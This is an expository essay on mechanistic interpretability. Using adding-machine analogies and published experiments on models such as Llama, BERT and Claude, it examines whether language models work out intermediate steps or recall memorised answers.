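Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that the goal of predicting the next word may favour more than memorising. Some internal grasp of physics, for example, would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. This is plausible for a textbook full of unfamiliar problems, which a model couldn't solve by recalling old ones, but less so for "Thanks for all the", which it can complete by remembering the novel's title. The argument shows only that a grasp of physics would be useful for prediction, and a model may not learn every useful method in training.

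Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanism a model uses for a particular task, since the same model may recall one answer and work out another. The transformer's equations allow both. Given 4 + 5 + 3, one layer could add 4 and 5 and write a representation of 9 into the running vector, and a later layer could read it and add 3. Alternatively, a single block could retrieve 12 directly. Only experiments on trained models can show which happens.

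## How can one test whether an inner state carries a step of a computation?

If a network computes 4 + 5 + 3 by first adding 4 and 5, some of its activations should represent 9, and the rest of the network should use them to reach 12. Researchers can look for such a state by reading the activations or by changing them. Reading them is easier, but it can't show whether the network uses them to reach the answer.

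### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. To look for the running sum, a researcher would run the network on many additions, save the activations at one layer for each one, and train the probe to predict the sum of the first two numbers. If the probe also predicts this sum correctly for new additions, the activations contain information about it.

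All three adding machines would pass this test, even though the tree and the flat table never add anything. After "4, 5", the adder's wheels show 9. The tree's active node shows which two digits came in, so a probe can learn which ten nodes go with 9. If we number the flat table's entries from 000 to 999, a probe can learn that the first two digits of entry 453 add up to 9.

A machine may also contain information that it never uses. If the adder prints its digits on a paper roll, a probe can learn from the roll that the first digit was a 4, but the roll has no effect on the answer. Language models may also contain unused information. Different prompts generally lead to different vectors, so a powerful enough probe could recover any property of the prompt, if necessary by computing it itself. Simple probes are less likely to compute the property themselves, but *The Non-Linear Representation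 Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) notes that researchers never settled how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

### Activation patching

Activation patching changes an activation and measures the effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two sentences about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
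2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
3. Compare the result with the model's normal answer, "Rome".

The source is the prompt that supplies the activation, and the base is the prompt that receives it. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. A smaller effect may only raise the probability of "Paris" relative to "Rome".

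Unlike a probe, this shows that the activation affects the output, but it doesn't show what the activation carries. "Paris" is the source's own answer, so the swap may have copied the finished answer rather than a step towards it. Replacing the final vector in the last layer would always have this effect, because the model predicts the next token from that vector alone. To find an intermediate step, we need a swap that should produce an answer neither run would give by itself.

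### Sufficient and necessary states

A swap tests whether a state is sufficient, meaning that changing it alone changes the output as expected. To test whether a state is necessary, researchers ablate (remove) it, for example by setting the activations to zero, and see whether the network still gives the right answers.

A part can be necessary without carrying any step of the computation. If we take out the axle on which the adder's wheels turn, the adder fails on every sum, but the axle doesn't represent a running sum.

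A machine may also work without a state that it normally uses. If a second adder takes over whenever the first one jams, jamming the first won't spoil any answers, even though it normally does all the adding. Makelov and colleagues mention that Tom McGrath and colleagues found such backups in large language models, where some components become active only after the researchers ablate another. So if a network still works without a state, that is evidence, but not proof, that it doesn't normally use the state.

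### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction uses such swaps to test a complete hypothesis about how a network reaches its answers. The hypothesis is a simple step-by-step model, *H*. For three digits *a*, *b* and *c*, it might be

*S* = *a* + *b*

*O* = *S* + *c*,

where *S* is the running sum and *O* the output. The network, or any other machine we want to test, is *L*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. An alignment between them specifies two things:

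- For each variable *X* of *H*, it picks out a set Π(*X*) of variables of *L*. These sets don't overlap, and some variables of *L* may belong to none of them.
- For each *X*, it gives a function π(*X*) that translates the values of the variables in Π(*X*) into a value of *X*.

Together, these functions provide a translation τ from states of *L* to states of *H*. They also provide a translation ω from interventions on *L* to interventions on *H*, where an intervention holds some variables at chosen values. *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that ω translates,

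τ(Run(*L*[*i*])) = Run(*H*[ω(*i*)]).

Here Run(*L*[*i*]) is the state that *L* reaches under the intervention. We must get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate the resulting state, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model. So *H* has to predict both the network's ordinary answers and what the network would do if we changed its inner states.

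In practice, researchers take the new values from the network's runs on other inputs. This is activation patching again, under the name interchange intervention. They make the matching swap in *H* and check whether both give the same final answer. The proportion of swaps that agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy. If there are *N* possible inputs and we swap one variable at a time from one source, it is

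IIA = (1/*N*²) Σ 𝟏[*L*(*b*, *s*) = *H*(*b*, *s*)].

The sum covers every pair of a base *b* and a source *s*. *L*(*b*, *s*) and *H*(*b*, *s*) are the answers after the swap, and 𝟏 is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. When the base and the source are the same, the swap changes nothing, so the pair tests only the network's ordinary behaviour.

A network can therefore answer every question correctly and still score below 100% on swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that computes "P and Q" correctly for all four combinations of true and false. The simple model has one inner variable for each input. Each variable allows 16 pairs of base and source, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the simple model's on six of them, so its accuracy on swaps is 26/32, or 81.25%.

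### The swap test on the adding machines

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, and the same test works on our adding machines. If the base is 1, 2, 3 (total 6) and the source is 4, 5, 6 (total 15), the running sum *S* is 3 in the base and 9 in the source. When we move the 9 into the base run, the simple model adds the base's last number, 3, and gives 12, which neither run would give by itself.

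- The adder gives 12. After the digits 1 and 2 its wheels show 3. We turn them to 9, where they stood after 4 and 5, and the last digit turns them to 12.
- The flat table can give only 6 or 15. Its one inner state is the entry it has found. If we leave the entry for "1, 2, 3" in place, it answers 6, and if we replace it with the entry for "4, 5, 6", it answers 15.
- The tree gives 12. We make "4, 5" the active node instead of "1, 2", and the answer stored there for a 3 is 12.

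Moving the flat table's entry gives the right result only when the base and the source have the same third digit. The table's interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore 10%, compared with 100% for the adder, even though the table gets every sum right.

The tree also scores 100%, but only because the alignment map groups its nodes by the sum of their digits. Whoever writes the map has to work out those sums, so the map already contains the addition we were looking for in the machine. A flat table that stored its three digits separately could also pass this way, since replacing the first two digits would leave it with "4, 5, 3".

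*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a stranger case with two circuits. The first has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One part checks whether the first two inputs match, another checks whether the last two match, and the output is 1 if these two results agree. In the second circuit, a part *D*₁ also checks whether the first two inputs match, but nothing depends on it. Another part, *D*₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies *D*₂.

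No part of the second circuit checks whether the last two inputs match, but an observer can work this out because they match exactly when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. A map that includes this calculation translates the second circuit exactly into the first. The translation treats the circuits as equivalent, even though two intermediate results jointly produce the answer only in the first. Geiger and colleagues therefore warn that we may find too many representations if we place too few limits on the maps.

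### Do "4, 5" and "3, 6" share a state?

In causal abstraction, each state of a machine can stand for at most one value of a given variable. A machine that kept only the first digit, for example, would be in the same state after "4, 5" and "4, 6". That state would have to stand for both of the sums 9 and 10, so the abstraction would fail.

But many states may stand for the same value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the mathematical term "fiber" for the set of states that a map translates into one value. The fiber of 9 contains one setting of the adder's wheels but ten of the tree's nodes, so we can tell the two machines apart by checking whether "4, 5" and "3, 6" lead to the same state.

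A language model's complete vectors differ from prompt to prompt, so we have to compare only the part that passes the swap test. If the model adds the way the adder does, that part should be the same, or nearly the same, after both pairs.

We can also test whether this part of the network still contains the separate digits. If it does, we should be able to replace the 4 with a 7 and leave the 5 unchanged, which would change the total of 4, 5 and 3 from 12 to 15. If the network has kept only the sum of 4 and 5, which is 9, there is no separate 4 to replace.

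The machine that looks up each new running sum in a small table also has just one state for 9, so a shared state doesn't prove that a machine adds the way the wheels do. To distinguish the lookup machine from the adder, we need a more detailed model, with separate variables for tens and units. Suppose the source run begins with 8 and 9, so that the adder's wheels show 17. If we move only the tens wheel's setting into the base run, the base's 03 becomes 13, and the last digit brings it to 16. We can't do this with a machine that stores each running sum as one undivided state, because it has no separate tens part to move.

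### Distributed alignment search

In a neural network, researchers don't know beforehand which activations to swap, and a variable may not have any activations to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "P and Q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden units:

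*h*₁ = 0.94P − 0.34Q

*h*₂ = 0.34P + 0.94Q.

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the base has P = 0 and Q = 1, and the source has P = 1 and Q = 1. If *h*₁ stood for P, moving it from the source to the base should make the answer "true". But the source's *h*₁ is 0.60 and the base's *h*₂ is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

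The two units together contain P and Q. If we plot *h*₁ and *h*₂ as a point on a graph and turn the axes by 20 degrees, one coordinate is P and the other is Q. When we swap the P coordinate, turn the axes back, and let the network continue, this time it outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation by training:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates to give each variable of the simple model.
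2. Rotate the base's and the source's activations with a matrix *R*. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, then undo the rotation.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its answer with the simple model's answer after the matching swap.
4. Adjust *R* slightly to make the expected answer more likely. Repeat this with many pairs of inputs, without changing the network itself.

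If *K*₁ keeps only the chosen coordinates and *K*₀ keeps only the others, the new activations in step 2 are

*h*(new) = *R*⁻¹(*K*₀*Rh*(base) + *K*₁*Rh*(source)).

Geiger and colleagues first applied the method to a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so "A, A, B, B" is true and "A, B, C, C" is false. The simple model first works out whether each pair matches. In the network's first layer, the rotations found by the search reached up to 100% accuracy, while swapping groups of whole neurons reached at most 73%. They then looked for a separate record of the first object inside the state for "the first pair matches", but the accuracy was 51%, about chance level. The network seems to have a state for the match itself, much as the adder has one for the sum.

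They got a different result with BERT, an early language model that they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, it follows that he is talking to someone in a car. The search found a state that appeared to carry the relation between "taxi" and "car", again with 100% accuracy. But the researchers could split this state almost perfectly into a record of each word, so at that layer BERT still had the two words, just as the tree has the two digits.

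The map can still add digits if we limit it to rotations. Suppose a network stores the first two digits as separate numbers and adds all three digits only at the end. Its state is (1, 2) in the base and (4, 5) in the source. Along an axis halfway between the two original axes, a point's position depends only on the sum of the two numbers. If we change the base's position along this axis to match the source's, (1, 2) becomes (4, 5), and the answer is 12. The search would report a running sum that the network never computes. The test for separate digits would reveal the mistake, because we could also swap the first digit by itself.

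### Misleading directions

Makelov and colleagues show that a swap can succeed along a direction the network doesn't use. Suppose that a component's state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but has no effect on the output. The second is 0 for both landmarks, but a positive value would make the model answer "Paris". Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

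Now we swap along the direction halfway between them, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The formula is

*h*(new) = *h*(base) + (*p*(source) − *p*(base))*v*,

where *p* is a state's position along *v*. The source is (1, 0) and the base is (−1, 0), so their positions are about 0.71 and −0.71. The difference times *v* is (1, 1), which turns the base into (0, 1). The second number is now positive, although it was 0 in both runs, and the model answers "Paris". The swap has used a difference that the model ignores to open a path that was closed for both prompts.

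Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model on the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Distributed alignment search picked out a direction in a feed-forward block that seemed to carry the names' positions, though earlier research had found that this block contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found such directions in the recall of facts. This may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them, since an edit can work by opening a dormant path whether or not the fact is stored there.

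They still see a use for the method. On the same task about names, they found a direction in the residual stream that did carry the position, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on how the model works. They argue that swaps in the residual stream are less likely to mislead.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations worth accepting. This is a good objection, because a direction that the network uses could overlap with one that later parts don't use. An unused component is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is false. Wu and colleagues also attribute the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their swaps. But the example with two numbers still shows that a swap can succeed even when the explanation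 is false.

### Maps that fit any network

Rotations are a strong restriction, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information in ways no rotation can isolate, so researchers have a reason to allow more flexible maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction on the maps, causal abstraction becomes trivial, because any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different states, that each layer has some state leading to each possible answer, and that the network's parts can be matched to the algorithm's steps in the right order.

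The flat table illustrates how this is possible. The base "1, 2, 3" leads to entry 123 and the source "4, 5, 6" to entry 456. An unrestricted map can take the 45 from the source's entry number, put it in front of the base's 3, and send the machine to entry 453, where the answer is 12. The flat table now passes the swap test it failed before, though nothing in it has changed. Putnam's argument about the rock relied on a similar freedom to choose which physical states count as which automaton states.

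A hint of the problem had appeared in 2023, when Geiger and colleagues tried distributed alignment search on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task of comparing pairs. The search failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input.

Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks as flexible maps. On the task of comparing pairs, they reached more than 80% accuracy even when the network under study had random weights. On the task about names, they reached 100% with randomly initialised language models from the Pythia family. These models had not been trained, so training can't explain the structure that the test found.

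Sutter and colleagues say their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting, in which the map relies on complete information about the network and its inputs. In an experiment, a map they trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another set. Testing maps on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard but an incomplete one, because many of their maps worked on new examples of a familiar kind.

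Linear maps seemed more trustworthy. As one of the Pythia models learned the task about names, the accuracy of the linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible maps were nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not turn it into a principled reason to prefer linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Researchers therefore risk missing a state that the network uses if the map is too simple, or finding one that isn't there if it is too flexible.

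### Can linear maps invent a step?

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that linear maps can also find a state that isn't there. They tried to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "is" would follow "The man next to the counter" and "are" would follow "The woman next to the counter". English has no such rule, and there is no reason to think a language model has learned one. Yet swapping this supposed state in a Pythia model had the intended effect. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it could also stretch and slant two of the coordinates.

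The map had connected a direction that distinguished male from female subjects with an unrelated direction that controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. The model may use the gender direction for other purposes, such as choosing between "he" and "she", unlike the disconnected direction in Makelov's example. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions are distinct and separate the relevant states clearly enough. Under stricter conditions, a suitable rotation also exists.

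A second experiment concerned a step that a model might plausibly take. Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. Other researchers had suggested that it might have a variable for carrying a one. There is a one to carry in 27 + 64 = 91, where the units add up to 11, but not in 18 + 11 = 29. Moving "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had found no variable that did this, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found one.

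Sutter and colleagues conclude that this variable is also a parasite. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. In a genuine case, where a singular or plural subject controlled the verb, the two directions could be lined up. The same information about carrying could also be used to change answers by amounts other than ten, which are unrelated to carrying. Removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

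Changing the variable was therefore sufficient to change the answer, but the variable was hardly necessary for addition. The ablation alone would be weak evidence for this, since the model might have a backup, but the angle between the directions also supports it. Llama may still have a state for carrying a one that this map didn't identify.

### When several explanations fit

A network may also pass the test of causal abstraction for more than one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which this happened, and in which one algorithm could fit the same network in different places. Several parts of a network could also each reproduce its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations.

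For example, suppose the flat table that keeps its three digits in separate places is given 1, 2, 3. If we replace the first two digits with those of 4, 5, 6, the table gives the total of 4, 5 and 3, as would an algorithm that begins by adding the first two digits. If we replace the last two instead, it gives the total of 1, 5 and 6, as would an algorithm that begins by adding the last two. The table fits both algorithms, although it carries out neither. The adder fits only the first, because it has no state for the sum of the last two digits.

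One pragmatic response in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* is to require only that an explanation help us predict or control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct a model's mistakes, but we can't use it to decide whether a machine works something out or looks it up, because "add the first two digits, then the third" predicts the tree's answers just as well as it predicts the adder's.

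Another response is to require an explanation to meet several independent criteria. This suits the present question better because the tests fail in different ways. The tree and the parasite in Llama both pass the swap test, but the tree has no shared state for 9, and removing the parasite makes almost no difference. A running sum would be much harder to dismiss if it passed all of these tests on new numbers, with a map that failed on an untrained network.

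## Do language models work out intermediate results before answering?

Most research on intermediate results in language models uses questions that take two steps. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, someone can first work out that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. A language model might do the same within a single forward pass. But "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" occur together in many texts, so the model might instead give a memorised answer without first identifying the state.

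### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they worked. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". To find out how, they built a simplified copy in which 30 million features replace the feed-forward blocks. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something people can recognise, such as Texas. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely.

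They then tested this explanation by changing activations in the real model:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for saying a capital hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.
- When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

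The first result supports component structure because changing one part of the model's state changed a second part but not a third. Together, the three results support joint production, because the features for Texas and for saying a capital can vary separately and the answer depends on both. The conclusion in the library example likewise depends on two beliefs.

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the third result, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. But "Sacramento" is also the right answer to the Oakland prompt, so the California features might have included part of that answer. Lindsey and colleagues treated the features for saying "Sacramento" as a separate group, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the path through Texas, so the model seems to recall the answer and work it out at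 the same time.

In another experiment, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could change the operation from "opposite" to "synonym", the word from "small" to "hot", or the language of the answer, each without altering the other two. Features taken from an English prompt worked in all three languages. This is good evidence of a shared cause, although they had to make the synonym features about six times as strong as normal to get this effect.

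The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only a small part of what the model was doing. They published successful cases, which they call existence proofs. So the Dallas experiment shows that this model can combine intermediate results, but not how often it does.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model had represented possible rhymes before it produced any of the second line, rather than only at the end. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the middle of the second line changed to suit "habit".

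They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." When they varied where they injected the feature in the rabbit poem, it worked only at the line break, which suggests that the injection did not simply make the model more likely to say the word at any point.

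This supports dependence over time on a small scale, because a state at the line break helps cause the states that produce the later words. It also supports joint production, because the new line fits both the injected word and the poem's first line. By contrast, if we moved a lookup tree's pointer to a node from another poem, the tree would continue that poem.

The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the researchers' simplified copy of it may lack features for some words.

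### Why two-step recall often fails

Earlier work on larger collections of questions gave weaker results. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate result is Stevie Wonder. They measured how strongly the model recalled him by converting an activation at the end of the song's title into scores for words.

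For the first step, the researchers checked whether the score for Stevie Wonder was higher with "Superstition" in the prompt than with, say, "Thriller". It was higher in about 70% of cases. For the second, they changed the activation to raise this score, and in 60% of cases the model's answer became more consistent with its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance alone would give 50% for each step. Both steps worked in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The evidence was much stronger for some kinds of question than for others, and larger models did better only on the first step.

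Yang and colleagues did not try to exclude memorised answers. They looked for a path through Stevie Wonder whether or not some other path mainly determined the answer. Their results therefore give modest support to the claim that the two steps are connected, but don't show that the model relies on the connection.

The second step may be weak partly because the first comes too late. A forward pass goes through each layer only once, so if the model identifies Stevie Wonder in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that could have supplied his mother's name. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones so that the model could try the missed step again, and it then answered some of the questions correctly. They tried many combinations of layers, so the experiment shows what the model could do with more steps, rather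 than how it normally answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises other studies in which a model retrieved the right intermediate result but its later layers often didn't use it.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts to rule out memorised answers. They trained models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on statements about fictional characters, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts always appeared in separate documents. The researchers then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. No text connected Russ with Showing, so a model could get the answer only by combining the two facts.

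The models had learned each fact almost perfectly. They usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Training on 450 examples of the same kind of question didn't help. To deal with the problem Biran and colleagues had found, Balesni and colleagues tried storing the first facts in earlier layers than the second facts, but that failed too.

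They suggest that the model learned to produce "Hay" in answer to one question and to recognise "Hay" in the wording of another. An activation that makes the model say "Hay" may not be in the right form to start a new search for Hay's birthplace. If so, the model knew both facts, but they did not jointly produce an answer, just as someone might hold both beliefs about the library and never put them together.

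The same study had two more encouraging results:

- When the researchers put the fictional facts in the prompt, among facts about ten other sets of characters, Llama 3 8B sometimes combined them correctly.
- When only the first fact was fictional, it answered about 20% of two-step questions. After learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, for example, it could sometimes say who created her favourite language.

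The second result is strong evidence that the model combined separately learned facts, because it couldn't have memorised an answer about a fictional person. But 20% is low for a model that recalled almost all of the first facts and about 65% of the second. The researchers also can't explain why the model can combine facts when one is fictional but not when both are. Since they checked only the answers here, we don't know what the intermediate states were like.

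*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studies puzzles whose prompts contain examples such as "Lausanne, Bern". To continue the pattern, a model has to identify the country a place belongs to and then name that country's capital. In Google's Gemma-2-27B, a small set of attention heads was responsible for identifying the country, which the prompt never mentions. This suggests that answers about different places share a cause.

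### Two or more steps in newer models

Newer models are much better at answering such questions immediately. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used real facts in combinations unlikely to appear in any text. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. To answer it, a model first needs the number 37. Greenblatt also chose types of question with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

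Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini's prompts for these scores also included the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the question but give the model more positions at which to compute. Without them, it scored 46% and 18%.

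These results count against the view that two-step recall is nearly always memorised, but they are behavioural, so they can't show which inner states produced the answers. Greenblatt also notes that Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns written reasoning off, so there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in writing without the test recording it.

Having many layers doesn't by itself give a transformer this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The models were given a text that states three people's birth years and says who was born in the same year as whom. Answering a question about it could take two steps, first from a person to someone born in the same year, then from that second person to the year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models were right about half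 the time, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

Even when a model answers correctly, it may not go through the steps in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) recorded the earliest layer at which they could read each intermediate result and the final answer from the activations of GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On two-step questions in Llama 3, the intermediate result was readable from about layer 5 on average and the answer from about layer 10, as we would expect. But on four-step questions, the answer was readable from about layer 4, before the first intermediate result at about layer 6.

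They conclude that the early layers recall many things related to the question, sometimes including the answer, and that later layers select from them. Disrupting the early activations made the model less likely to give the right answer, so the early recall seems to have some effect. The effect was larger in weaker models and on questions with more steps. The questions were about real facts, so the models may have learned direct associations with some of the answers. A correct answer to a four-step question therefore may not involve a four-step inference, but this doesn't undermine the experiments in which changing an intermediate result changed the answer.

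Researchers have found clearer chains of intermediate results in a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, so a result that appears in a late layer can still be used on the next pass. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports experiments on a model that followed chains of ten facts. When the researchers replaced the part of an activation that identified one item in the chain, the next few items changed to match, though the effect didn't always reach the end of the chain. This is evidence that the model's internal states have component structure and that later intermediate results depend on earlier ones, but it comes from a research model with a different design from most language models.

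### Anthropic's research on unspoken words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a larger study of what it described as its models' internal thoughts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model likely to say a particular word at some point, even if it isn't about to say it now. They call their method the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it computes the average effect of a small change in the running vector on the final layer's vectors at the same position and later ones:

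*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(ℓ).

*J*ℓ is an average over a thousand ordinary texts. Combining it with the model's stored vectors for output tokens gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. If an activation points strongly in the direction for "spider", it contains something that would, in many contexts, lead the model to output "spider".

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens found it in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then exchanged the activations' coordinates along the directions for "spider" and "ant":

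*h*(new) = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*).

Here *V* contains the two directions, *c* contains the activation's coordinates along them, and σ swaps the two coordinates. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

This design avoids two problems with earlier swaps. The direction for "ant" comes from a thousand ordinary texts, not from a second run on a question about ants, so the swap couldn't have copied the answer from that run. The researchers also didn't train the directions to produce the result they wanted, which they would have done if they had searched for an alignment map.

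They repeated the experiment with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the direction for "ant" already contained some of the answer "6", they compared these swaps with swaps of the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate result took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model uses the animal to find the number. This is the best evidence so far that large commercial models work out some answers in steps.

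The states also seem to be necessary. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this intervention cut accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to near zero, but changed most predictions of ordinary text much less. In contrast, removing the supposed variable for carrying a one in Llama 3.1 had made almost no difference.

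The study also provides the most direct evidence of a shared cause. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for questions about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the matching answer about China each time. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly, so the model may have represented the concept in some other way.

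A state that serves many purposes is more like a belief than the adder's 9 is, but another experiment shows the limits of this comparison. While the model read passages in Spanish, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model then said that a passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. A single belief that the passage was in Spanish should have guided all these tasks, so the model seems to have had separate states for using the language and for answering questions about it.

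*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text. In one test, researchers showed a model the Canadian flag and asked for the region containing the country's capital. When they changed the components related to the country, the answer changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Changing the components for both the country and its capital gave them more control over the answer than changing those for the country alone. This suggests that a change to the first intermediate result can affect the second and, through it, the answer.

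The Jacobian lens mostly detects concepts that have a one-token name, and it shows them only as a list. If it finds "spider", "legs" and "eight" together, we still don't know how the model relates them, as Gurnee and colleagues point out.

### Keeping track of who believes what

To answer some questions, a model has to keep track of which things belong together. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other is doing. If we ask what Carla believes the cup contains, the answer is coffee, but for Bob the answer is unknown.

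According to the researchers, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word for each drink, it stores the marks for the matching character and container. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their marks to find the right drink's mark, "second", and then uses that mark to find the drink itself. The researchers call each search a lookback, because attention heads look back to an earlier place in the text.

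They tested the last step in Llama-3-70B with a second story that reversed the characters' order and used new drinks. Carla now filled her cup first, with tea, so the correct mark was "first". They moved the activation at the last token from this story into the original one:

- If they moved it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". By then the activation contained the finished answer from the second story.
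- If they moved it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". The activation then contained the mark "first", and beer was the first drink in the original story.

Neither story has "beer" as the answer to the question about Carla, so the result passes the swap test that we used on the adding machines. It also rules out a memorised answer, because only the position of the drink was carried over from the second story. The marks for the character and the container jointly select the drink, which supports joint production. The researchers also traced how the marks pass between places over several layers, which is evidence of component structure.

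The lookback is a kind of table lookup, but the model fills in the table while it reads. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson objected to Blockhead because the contents of its nodes were in place before the first input arrived. That objection doesn't apply here, since the model creates the entry linking Carla, the cup and coffee only by processing the story. To this extent, the model has dependence over time.

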